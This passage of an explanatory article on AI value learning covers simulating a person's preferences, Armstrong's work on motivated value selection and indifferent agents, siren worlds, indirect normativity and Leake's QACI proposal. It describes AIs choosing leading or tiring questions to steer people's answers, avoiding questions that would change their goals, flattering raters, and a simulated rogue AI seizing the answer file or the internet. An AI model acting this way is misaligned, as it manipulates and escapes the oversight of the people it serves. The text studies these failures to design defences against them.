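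The ratings need to reflect the stakes. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur takes the detour because its rating is higher.

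The AI can ask about an outcome by describing the end result, such as the brother out of debt and the woman's savings £5,000 lower. The AI can then use plans that she could not have judged step by step, because she only has to like the result. However, she must notice anything wrong with the result from the description, and for a very powerful AI the result could be the whole future.

She has to supply much more information to define a utility function. If a grocery order can include or leave out each of 20 items, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible baskets, and the function must assign a number to each. The usual way to find those numbers is to ask her about gambles. Suppose the night bus is worth 0 to her and the fast train is worth 10. If she would be just as happy with the slow train as with a 70 per cent chance of the fast train and a 30 per cent chance of the bus,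 then the slow train is worth 7. Few people know such figures about themselves, and they can talk about their likes and dislikes for hours without defining a utility function.

### How the answer changes

Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question, its place in the questionnaire and even the interviewer can change people's answers. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reviews this work, including the common precaution of giving different wordings to different parts of a sample. An accurate simulation's answers should therefore change with the wording as much as the person's would, but no more.

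Language models often react to messages much more strongly than people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulated an experiment on the effects of news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. The messages had moved people's views on the topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average. They moved respondents simulated from demographic descriptions by 0.64 with the model Qwen and by 0.45 with Gemma. The paper's own method of building personas reduced the effect to between 0.39 and 0.48 for Qwen and to 0.31 for Gemma. The simulations still reproduced the pattern of effects across topics, with a correlation of at least 0.81 for Qwen. A simulation can therefore get the direction of a message's effect right but exaggerate its size three to six times.

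*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites a finding that models react to changes of wording that do not affect people's answers. In a small check on three models, *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reversed the order of the answer options. Older respondents simulated by the model Terra scored 0.5 points above younger ones with the standard order and 1.67 points below them with the reverse order. In the other two models, the gap changed size but not direction. Each condition had only six answers, so the figures are rough, but a developer who tried only one order with Terra would have drawn a conclusion that depended on that order.

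Earlier questions may affect a simulation more than a person, too. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) points out that people keep their experiences and political identities when nobody mentions them, while a model session has only the identity that the prompt supplies. The woman remembers thirty years of her brother whatever the previous question was, but her simulation may have only a few letters and a question about her pension to draw on.

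Developers must also choose how to read a model's answer. They can take the model's most probable first word, or let it write freely and interpret the text. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which these two methods often gave different answers.

The person's mood also matters. In the Columbia studies, people and their digital twins wrote about gratitude or about lacking control. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that both exercises affected the twins' reported feelings more than the people's. A developer who wants the answer the woman would give when calm can describe her as calm in the prompt, but the simulation may exaggerate her calmness.

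If the simulated person has had three glasses of wine, she might agree to a loan at once. Most people would disregard that answer, and so would she the next morning. The simulation correctly gives both her drunk and sober answers, so preferring the sober one requires a normative assumption. Tiredness is a harder case because many people are slightly tired for much of their lives, and an answer given only when fully rested may reflect a state they are rarely in.

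The assistant may also know things that she doesn't. Suppose it has read a message in which her brother mentions gambling debts. If the assistant leaves this out, the simulated woman answers without knowing about the debts. If it tells her, she knows more than the real woman on the mountain, and her answer may reflect her anger at having just found out. The assistant can't tell her everything, so someone must choose which facts she hears, and a one-sided selection can mislead her even if every fact is true.

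It must also decide whether to tell her that she is a simulation. Christiano worries that people who found themselves in a thought experiment might change their priorities and care less about the real world. The simulated woman might be more generous because she won't have to live without the money, or more interested in what happens to her after the interview. To hide this from her, the developer has to invent a scene, perhaps an ordinary morning at her desk with her brother's letter in front of her. Christiano thinks a few hours of thought in such conditions would be close enough to real life, but is less confident about very long reflection.

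### Questions chosen for the answers they produce

If an AI chooses its own questions, it can use all of these effects to get the answer it wants. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that it could put certain questions to certain people, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. It could also exploit differences in how people react to similar choices. In the trolley problem, for example, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing that person in front of it. With a simulation, the AI could try thousands of wordings in private and then record only the one that best produces the answer it wants.

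An AI might want to do this because it already has some values while it is learning others. In Armstrong's Cake or Death example, an AI thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask someone which is right before it acts.

A badly designed version judges its future actions by its present, divided values. It expects that asking will lead to one cake or three deaths with equal probability, and it gives half weight to each kind of result, so asking is worth

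0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask.

A better version judges each future action by the values it will hold at the time. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so this AI asks. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it again avoids the question. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask and would have given something up to get the answer. An AI with a good simulation of the person can usually predict the answer, so it will often be in this position.

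Armstrong gives two conditions that together remove the incentive:

1. The AI judges its future actions by the values it will have when it takes them.
2. The AI cannot predictably shift its own values by anything it does. For every utility function *u*, action *a* and fact *h*,

E[*P*(*u* is correct | *h*, *a*)] = *P*(*u* is correct | *h*)

The left side is the probability the AI expects to give *u* after taking the action, and the right side is the probability it gives *u* now. An answer can still move this probability from 50 per cent to 0 or 100, provided the AI considers those two outcomes equally likely. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must already value cake. The same rule applies to ordinary beliefs, since someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today.

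The condition has to hold given every fact, because an AI can have a reason to avoid an answer even if, on average, the answer doesn't make either option more likely to be right. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be right, and the AI will be able to produce three of one and one of the other but doesn't know which is which. A reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the one that is harder to produce. Hearing this would leave cake and death equally likely, but it would reduce what the AI expects to achieve from 1.5 to 1, so the AI would prefer not to hear it.

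Under the second condition, the smoker's assistant must not be able to change what it counts as her preference by asking at six instead of at breakfast. One way to achieve this is to decide in advance that only her answer at breakfast counts. Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that meets the condition in general, and he thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

### The indifferent agent

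He therefore proposes a simpler remedy, an agent that is *indifferent* to changes in its values. When a signal replaces its utility function *u* with a new one, *v*, the agent also receives a correction that cancels whatever it expected to gain or lose:

new utility = *v* − E(*v* | the switch happens) + E(*u* | the switch fails)

Suppose the assistant's goal is to fill the usual order, and it expects a utility of 10 if it keeps that goal. If the smoker's answer gives it the goal of helping her quit, it expects a utility of 4 by the new measure, *v*. After the switch its utility is *v* − 4 + 10, which it expects to equal 10, so it gains nothing by provoking or preventing her answer. To give the last term a meaning, Armstrong sends the signal through a device that has a tiny chance of permanently blocking it.

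He proves that such an agent maximises *u* before the switch and *v* afterwards, with no incentive to block or encourage the change. The drawback is that it doesn't prepare for the change either. If the assistant expects the smoker to announce on Friday that she is quitting, it may still buy a year's supply of cigarettes on Thursday because they are on offer. It has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other AIs without one. Because it doesn't care which goal it ends up with, it also has no reason to ask her a fair question, so someone else would have to write the questions.

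### Judging a plan before it changes the judge

Approval-directed agents have a more direct protection against one kind of manipulation. In a version of an example by Christiano, flattering the woman raises all her ratings by 0.2, but whatever her mood, she rates honesty 0.1 above flattery:

| | Her rating of honesty | Her rating of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| If the AI has not flattered her | 0.6 | 0.5 |
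| If the AI has flattered her | 0.8 | 0.7 |

An AI that maximises the rating it actually receives will flatter her, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. An approval-directed AI compares the two ratings within a row, so it is honest. To do this it needs her rating of an action it didn't take, which is easy to get from a simulation.

Byrnes returned to this idea in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA is a training scheme that Christiano developed for such agents, and Byrnes doubts that it would work well. If the AI judges plans by the person's current views, a plan to brainwash her gets a low score because it would appall her now. Byrnes thinks people do something similar. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and would love to have his approval. But Alex won't trick Hugh into believing that he is honest, because as soon as he considers it, he imagines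 Hugh disapproving.

Two problems remain, and Byrnes does not claim to have solved either. First, a planning AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations of plans in a form no human could read, so a learned imitation of the person has to make them. Nobody knows what happens when the imitation and the person disagree. Second, the imitation understands no more than the person does. If the AI wondered about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, neither would have an opinion. One reader also asked what would correct the imagined person if their approval drifted from what is good, since there is no outside feedback.

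### Options that exploit mistakes in approval

Even if the AI asks a fair question and doesn't alter the woman's mind, she can approve of something bad because she misjudges it. An AI that searches for whatever she would approve of most is likely to find bad options that she misjudges in this way.

Armstrong illustrates this with an evil AI that can do nothing except design future worlds for people to inspect. It designs a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering among more details than any inspector could check. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds for the most attractive one can find them without an evil AI or anyone else intending it. Armstrong also describes *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil but score highly because they are extremely good at seeming good. People in a marketing world might spend almost all their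 time announcing that they are happy in case someone is watching, unlike people in a happy world.

A simple model shows the effect of ordinary mistakes. Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person's errors of judgement follow another, independent of the first, with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The score of an option is its true value plus the error, so scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²). The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The AI picks the option with the highest score, which is on average

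3.24 × √(1 + *s*²)

Only a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + *s*²) of a high score is real value, so the option is worth on average

3.24 ÷ √(1 + *s*²)

| Standard deviation of the errors | Score of the winning option | True value of that option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

As the errors grow, the winning option gets worse even though its score rises. A developer who saw only the scores would think the system in the last row was the best of the three.

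More search still helps in this model. If *s* is 1, the best-scoring of a million options has an average score of 6.9 and an average true value of 3.4. Both the true value and the gap between it and the score are larger than with fewer options. However, this result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare.

Now suppose that one option in a million is a siren, which outscores every ordinary option but has a value of −100. A search of 1,000 options includes a siren about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the average value of the winner falls only from 2.3 to 2.2. If the person's judgement is equally good but the search covers a million options, it includes at least one siren 63 per cent of the time, and the average value of the winner is about −62.

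### Less search and more questions

Armstrong's main defence is to search less hard. The AI could choose at random among the options the person finds acceptable or, as a reader suggested, take the first acceptable option it finds. In the example with sirens, a random option with a score above 2 is worth about 1.3 and is a siren only about once in 79,000 choices, however many options the AI considers. That value is lower than the 2.2 from a search of 1,000 options but far higher than the −62 from a search of a million.

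He also suggests limiting the search to the results of decisions that people actually face. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible worlds. That is a lot, but the worlds differ in ways that people consider important, and nobody has designed them to impress an inspector. This defence fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that optimises for approval.

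Another defence is to reduce the errors by asking each question in many ways. *QSTN* (2025) presents a tool that reverses the order of questions and answer options, swaps in synonyms and rephrases whole questions. Suppose the errors have a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3), of which 8 comes from the wording and 1 is the same for every wording. Averaging over 16 unrelated wordings reduces the variance to 8/16 + 1 = 1.5. The best of 1,000 options is then worth 3.24 ÷ √2.5, or about 2.0, instead of 1.0. More wordings cannot raise it above 2.3, because the error common to all wordings remains.

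A simulation that tends to give respectable answers will probably do so however the question is worded, so averaging across wordings won't remove that bias. Averaging can also show that there was little preference to find. *Probable but Not Valid* cites a finding that correcting models' survey answers for the order and labelling of the options moves them towards an even spread.

The AI can also use the simulation to decide when to ask the real person. Let *p* be the probability that the simulated answer is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *k* the cost of asking. The AI should ask when

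*p* × *L* > *k*

If the simulation has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, choosing a brand of rice that is £2 worse for the woman has an expected cost of 20p, which doesn't justify interrupting her holiday. Lending £5,000 against her wishes has an expected cost of up to £500, so the assistant should wait until she is back, unless the delay would harm her brother more. The rule depends on a realistic estimate of *p*, the chance that the simulation is wrong. Disagreement between wordings is a useful warning that *p* is high, but agreement doesn't prove that it is low, because some errors are common to all the wordings.

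### Learning to ask real people good questions

When an AI does ask the real person, it still has to choose the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can do this well. In their method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), the model uses the conversation so far to choose each new question. Someone describing their reading tastes might mention science and forget tennis, but a question about hobbies would bring it up.

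The researchers recruited 388 people and gave each of them five minutes to convey their preferences by one of several methods. In the three GATE versions, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a description of what they wanted or, in one of the three subject areas, labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict that person's answers to new cases:

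- which of 16 articles they would like to read;
- whether it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations;
- which of 54 email addresses they thought were valid.

Methods scored higher if they quickly raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. Open questions did better than the existing methods on articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions on the moral cases. Participants generally found the GATE versions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. The results support asking people questions over having them describe themselves, at least for small tasks. But each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 participants, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

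Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of yes answers between people who had talked to the model and people who had written a description, and found no clear difference. These were different people, though, so individual changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The model also had no goal that a particular answer would have advanced, so the experiment does not test the manipulation that worries Armstrong.

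Others have built on an earlier version of GATE, released in 2023. One system, OPEN, adds a statistical method for choosing the most informative question. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) reports that OPEN learned people's preferences better than either a language model or the statistical method alone, but could ask only for comparisons over a fixed set of features.

STaR-GATE instead trains a model to ask better questions by practising on simulated people. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas, including June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn and has a cat called Monet. The training then repeated these steps:

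1. A small model, Mistral 7B, receives a request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and asks a simulated user up to three questions. A larger model, Mixtral, plays the user from the persona, which Mistral cannot see.
2. GPT-4, which can see the persona, writes an ideal response to the request.
3. Out of ten such conversations, the researchers keep the one that makes the ideal response most probable, and train Mistral on its questions and on a response based on them.

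After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's responses above the original model's on 72 per cent of the test tasks. Training on the questions alone made the responses worse, because the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Conversations in which the wrong persona answered also made the ideal response more probable, though by a smaller amount, so some of the improvement did not depend on the individual.

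The trained model's highest win rate fell to 65 per cent when Mistral played the user and 62 per cent when Gemma did. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that these models may be worse at playing the user, but also recommend training with several different simulated users. No real person took part in the conversations or judged the responses, so the 72 per cent win rate may partly reflect questions that suit Mixtral's way of playing June.

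## Letting the simulated person deliberate before answering

Even when a question is well worded, a person's answer depends on what they know and how long they have thought about it. The smoker may never have compared nicotine patches with gum, and may have spent little time deciding whether to quit. An accurate simulation of her has the same gaps. But an AI could go beyond her first answer and try to work out what she would conclude with good information, no distractions and years to think, without delaying the grocery order due on Thursday.

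This is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The extraction step becomes

*E*(*S*) = whatever *S* concludes after deliberating in environment *T*

The developer doesn't need to know what the woman wants, but does have to describe *T*, which includes how long she thinks, what she can read and whom she can talk to.

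### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their *volition*. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. Now suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Killing Steve is then not part of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, a smoker's volition probably excludes cigarettes if she wishes she didn't crave them.

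Yudkowsky suggests three provisional measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would resent both finding cigarettes in the order and not finding them. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, but he might need years of education to follow what his extrapolated self thinks about computer code.

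Yudkowsky would much more readily let a distant future self warn against an action than recommend one that the present person can't understand. He also thinks people helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, a LessWrong reference page, quotes his explanation of "coherent". An extrapolated person may not be consistent, so the AI should act only on the parts of their volition that are, and should keep options open where their reflection could reach different conclusions.

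Yudkowsky's full proposal combines the volitions of everyone alive, but he does not specify the procedure even for Fred alone. In his description, the AI takes in what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition.

### Christiano's 2012 definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to say exactly what the procedure could be. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises how the book presents the proposal. In outline, it works like this:

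1. Researchers collect very detailed data about one real person. The model *M* is defined as the simplest system that would match the data.
2. *M* goes into a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power and the ability to make copies of itself.
3. *M* deliberates, with the help of the copies and whatever they build.
4. Whatever *M* finally reports determines the AI's utility.

If the data consist of inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, … and the person's responses *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, …, the model is

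*M* = the shortest program with *M*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *y*<sub>*i*</sub> for every recorded pair

Many programs match the data, including one that just stores a long list of the recordings and outputs nonsense for every other input. Requiring the program to be simple should rule out such lists in favour of a program that works more like the person.

Some people worried that minds are too fragile to simulate this way, since a slightly wrong model of a brain might behave nothing like its owner. In a discussion called *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano replied that fragility makes the person easier to specify, because wrong models soon make predictions that don't match the data and can be ruled out. This is a good answer for situations like those in the recordings. But no recording shows what the person is like after a thousand years of thought, so models that fit all the data could still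 make different predictions about that.

The AI would not have to run the procedure, which nobody could do. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog post that is mostly critical of the proposal, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup>". Nobody can count those primes, but the phrase still specifies one number, which mathematicians can estimate. An AI might similarly estimate what *M* would report and improve its estimate as it learned more.

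Christiano's design also avoids some of the assumptions in MetaEthical.AI, which has to find a person's standards for deciding what to value. Christiano's design leaves the simulated person to work out what values are, and a commenter in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred it for this reason.

Christiano claimed that the proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and the results would not obviously be terrible. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition let critics make precise objections. He also thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time,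 such as a simulated person with no deadline.

One reader compared this approach to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to fixing global warming. Another liked it but pointed out that it would fail if the simulated person were a fool, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person was intelligent enough.

The blog post objects that decisions about what to include in the model are also ethical decisions. One reason to leave out hunger is that the post's author is less charitable when hungry. But being able to go hungry also seems to be part of what makes people care about others who are hungry. The post suggests a compromise in which the model can feel hunger but makes no decisions while hungry. A developer would face many such choices and could easily mistake them for purely technical ones.

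### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and alignment, doubted that an AI could use such an abstract definition. An AI might be very good at acquiring power and still have no idea what a hypothetical person would report after centuries in a hypothetical environment, so it would have no useful information about its goal even though the goal was precisely defined.

Christiano replied that humans can say something about what the process would produce, so an AI as intelligent as a human should be able to as well, perhaps by noticing that it can watch people or ask them. The AI only has to understand roughly what the definition is for. He admitted that the AI has to assume something about which worlds are likely in order to connect a piece of mathematics with the people around it, and that this assumption might be wrong. The AI might also decide that it was probably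 living in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives, and draw very different conclusions about its goal. Christiano expected a properly formulated decision theory to avoid both problems.

Wei Dai also objected that the AI might influence the hypothetical person. In Christiano's version, the process produces a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI can't send a message into a hypothetical environment, but the person there can think about the AI. She might choose an easy goal over an ambitious one because she predicts that the AI would do badly at the ambitious one. If the AI knows that she is predicting its behaviour, it has a reason to be the kind of AI that does badly at ambitious goals. Wei Dai thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of output the person produces.

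Another participant suggested that the simulated person's process should take no input from the AI, never run a copy of it, and produce its result blindly. Christiano thought this was right only at the beginning. Once the simulated people are powerful enough, they should let the AI into the process, because that is how they control it. Wei Dai took him to mean that keeping the AI out is a safety rule that the simulated researchers may drop once they understand enough theory. They could be wrong about when that is, and nobody outside the process could correct them.

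### The 2021 revision

Christiano returned to the definition in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. He told Wei Dai that he had changed the definition mainly because it was unclear whether an AI could reason about the old one. He was also uneasy about relying on hypothetical people who live very differently from real ones and might reach different conclusions.

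The new definition replaces the hypothetical environment with possible futures of the real world. Roughly, a person today delegates to someone in a possible future, who delegates to someone further on, and so on. The AI protects these people while they live and think, and the judgements at the end of the chain determine how good its present actions are. The AI now has to predict what people would say and what would happen in the world, instead of working out the result of an enormous computation. Any AI capable of seeking power should be good at predicting what would happen in the world.

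Wei Dai saw two new difficulties. The chain might lead to someone in a very unlikely world, and an AI can be good at seeking power without being able to predict such a world. The people at the end of the chain would also be busy with their own lives. To get their opinion about what someone should do today, one could copy them into a virtual room and explain the situation, but then they would know they were not in the real world, which the revision was meant to avoid.

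Christiano answered that the people in the chain should be very similar to people who will really exist, and that the AI should ask them only what they want for their own future. Suppose the AI is considering a plan that would leave it with few resources. In the resulting future, people ask for something the AI can't provide. Their disappointment counts against the plan, even though they never had to assess the plan or compare their world with another.

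Christiano didn't think this fully worked. People in a possible future might become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI will avoid the actions that lead to that future and they will never exist, so they have a reason to keep quiet. He thought other ways of defining values had even worse problems of this kind, or avoided them only by being vague about what "values" means.

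### Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, has proposed a definition that uses a short stretch of a real person's past. It is called QACI, for *question-answer counterfactual interval*. A *counterfactual question* is one that the person was never asked, and its answer is defined as what they would have said. Leake explains the plan with a user called Cindy, who knows how the whole scheme works:

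1. A program uses Cindy's webcam, and perhaps other sources, to generate a gigabyte of random data. This file is the *question*. The program stores it on her computer and shows it to her.
2. After an interval, which might be a day, Cindy saves another file, the *answer*.
3. She then starts an AI. Its goal is to maximise whatever utility function the answer would have contained if the question had read "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill the gigabyte.

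The random data serve only to locate Cindy and contain no information about what she wants. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so there is practically no chance that the same file exists anywhere else by accident, and an AI can find Cindy by finding the file. It can then learn about her by any means, including scanning her brain. PreDCA also looks for its user in the past, but it infers what the user wants from behaviour, whereas QACI relies on what Cindy would write.

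A day is not long enough to work out what a superintelligent AI should do, but Cindy can answer with a mathematical expression that includes the result of another interval, rather than a finished utility function. The counterfactual Cindy might make a little progress, write notes, and answer "whatever I would say if the question were these notes". In the next interval, Cindy starts the same day again with no memory of the previous one, but finds the notes on her screen. She can continue for as many rounds as she needs, and can start several at once.

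The interval ends before the AI starts, so nothing the AI does can change how Cindy behaved during it. The AI therefore lacks the usual incentive to flatter her or tire her out, but a counterfactual Cindy can still think about the AI, as in Wei Dai's objection.

### Finding the file in the world

Leake and Persson, who worked on QACI at the research organisation Orthogonal, have written the plan as mathematics. Their definition covers every world that a computer could in principle generate, so it does not assume any particular physics. It gives some worlds more weight than others and searches all of them for Cindy's question. The AI also receives two large sets of observations, one from before the question was generated and one from after, to help it identify the right world.

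A candidate location for the file consists of two programs. One, *f*, splits a complete description of the world at some moment into the file and everything else. The other, *g*, puts a file back and returns a complete description of the world. To replace the question, we run *f*, swap in another file of the same length, and run *g*.

With enough ingenuity, someone could write programs that "find" Cindy's file in the vibrations of a rock. The definition therefore gives each candidate a weight, which in simplified form is

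weight = simplicity of *f* and *g* × *P*(*w*) × average of [shared past of *w* and *w*′ ÷ (running time of *g* + running time of *f*)]

Here *w* is the world with the real file, *P*(*w*) is its weight under the assumed physics, and *w*′ is the same world with a replacement file. The average is taken over all possible replacement files.

*Simplicity* penalises the long translation table that the rock would need. In one version that Leake and Persson sketch, each extra bit of program length divides the weight by four. Programs can share information, so the definition counts the instructions for reading the memory of Cindy's laptop only once, rather than once for every file on it.

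*Running time* penalises programs that do an enormous amount of work to find the file, since they may be calculating it themselves.

*Shared past* measures how easily both worlds could have come from the same history. For every earlier state *p* of the world, one multiplies three probabilities and adds up the results:

shared past = sum over *p* of *P*(*p*) × *P*(*p* leads to *w*) × *P*(*p* leads to *w*′)

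Many earlier states could have led to either world if the replacement changes only the file, but if *g* also gives Cindy a different childhood, few earlier states could have led to both, so the weight is low.

Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Each row has the same *P*(*w*).

| Candidate | Length of programs | Running time | Shared past | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
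| Changes only the file | 1,000 bits | 1,000 steps | 0.1 | 1 |
| Faster but slightly longer | 1,010 bits | 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Also changes Cindy's morning | 1,000 bits | 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Ten extra bits cost a factor of about a million, so a tenfold gain in speed hardly helps.

An attacker could also copy the file later and hope that the definition selects the copy. To prevent this, Leake and Persson count only the worlds with the highest *P*(*w*) for each pair of programs. Since *P*(*w*) falls as time passes, this should select the file closest in time rather than a later copy.

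### Signing and reading the answer

The definition finds answers in the same way. It considers every possible text and adds up the weights of the places where that text appears in the future of the replaced question. Without some precaution, a short text such as "42" would appear on buses, in books and on other people's computers. So the answer must carry a signature:

signed answer = hash(answer + question) + answer

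In this formula, "+" means joining two texts together, and a *hash* is a function that turns a text into a string that looks random and changes completely if one letter changes. A bus with "42" on it has no such signature, and an answer to a different question has the wrong one. The hash must also take a lot of computation, presumably so that *f* and *g* have to find a signed answer in the world rather than produce one themselves. Leake and Persson would like a more formal way to check this. One reader could not see the purpose of the signatures, partly because the presentation had a lot of mathematics and little explanation.

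The answer is then evaluated as a mathematical expression. "1+2" has the value 3, while "hello" has no value and is ignored. A usable answer must produce a rule that scores each action available to the AI from 0 to 1. Leake and Persson chose to score actions because the mathematics is simpler and they saw no clear advantage in using a utility function over outcomes. The answer can refer to the question, the observations and the hypothesis about physics, which lets it start further rounds.

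Different hypotheses about the world can lead to different scores for the same action, so the last step combines the scores. A weighted average could be used. If hypotheses with 90 per cent of the weight give an action 0.8 and the rest give it 0.2, its combined score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would leave less room for threats, but have not settled on one. The AI then chooses a single action that it expects to score highly.

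### Errors over many rounds

Cindy might be hit by a truck during the interval, or spill coffee on her keyboard and accidentally type valid mathematics that she didn't intend. Such accidents are unlikely in any one round, but she may need a great many rounds. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of a ruinous error, a chain of a million rounds fails 63 per cent of the time.

Leake would reduce this risk by putting 1,000 slight variations of each question to 1,000 Cindys, discarding garbled answers and combining the rest. If each Cindy has an independent 1 per cent chance of an accident, about ten answers will be missing or useless. But this doesn't help with errors that the Cindys share. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance per round that a persuasive bad idea convinces all of them, a chain of 1,000 rounds fails about 10 per cent of the time. Leake has no solution to this, but thinks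 such ideas are unlikely enough that the plan is still promising.

Later simulations of Cindy can also correct earlier ones if the notes show the mistake. A gigabyte holds about a billion letters, so there is room for many notes. But it is harder to write down the unease that would have made Cindy recheck something the next morning.

Unlike Christiano's isolated model, Cindy also spends the interval in an ordinary world with other people. One reader pointed out that small differences between rounds could add up until, in one round, somebody else builds a dangerous AI. That AI might realise it was in a simulation, take over the answer file and write its own goal there. Leake could only hope that this never happens during the interval, and conceded that such an AI could probably deceive all 1,000 Cindys.

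### Counterfactuals and attackers

One reader asked whether it is clear what would have happened if a webcam's random noise had spelled out a question in English followed by a billion spaces, since this would be such a strange event. Leake replied that the mathematics always gives a definite result, though it could be wrong. For example, the definition might find the file in an unintended place or insert the replacement in an unintended way. The reader suggested that the AI should remain uncertain about how to reason about counterfactuals and try to estimate how people would want it to. Leake thought that accuracy would be enough, and that adding human intentions at this level would be difficult and probably unnecessary.

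Cindy knows that the real file is random, so if she finds a readable question in it, she can tell that she is in a counterfactual. A developer might hide this from the walker when asking about a loan, but it can't be hidden from Cindy. QACI has to rely on her working carefully even though she knows that she may not exist after the day ends.

Because the definition searches all possible worlds, it might also find one in which somebody has faked the scenario. A distant civilisation could simulate Cindy's room and choose the answer itself. PreDCA has a step meant to discard such hypotheses. Leake was not confident that a large random file would prevent the attack, and suggested cryptography as a further defence. A commenter in *an argument against indirect normativity* discusses a related danger, in which a remote attacker takes over an AI by blackmailing it. The commenter thinks this threatens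 many kinds of AI, whether or not their goals are indirect, and that nobody yet knows how to describe an AI that would be immune.

QACI also needs the AI to behave well before it knows its goal. In Leake's story, the AI takes control of the internet and turns uninhabited parts of the world into computers so that it can make better guesses about Cindy's answer. Leake expects it to be careful, because causing damage would probably be very bad under whatever goal Cindy picks. Another reader doubted this, and thought that anyone able to make an AI do this safely would already have solved most of the alignment problem. One supporter of the plan worried instead that an AI that can never be sure it has found the right file might do nothing forever.

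QACI remains a mathematical proposal. Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they leave the hash and the rule for combining scores unfinished. The plan also requires an AI that will maximise whatever formula its developers give it. Critics told Leake that nobody knows how to build such an AI, and developers currently train AI systems on examples and feedback instead. Some of the critics still valued the work, since a formula that would lead to a good future if an AI followed it would at least give researchers something to aim for.

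### Drift in isolation

Another problem for any definition based on long reflection is that the passage of time can itself change a person's preferences. The smoker might change her mind because she has found a better argument, or only because she has spent forty years in a room.

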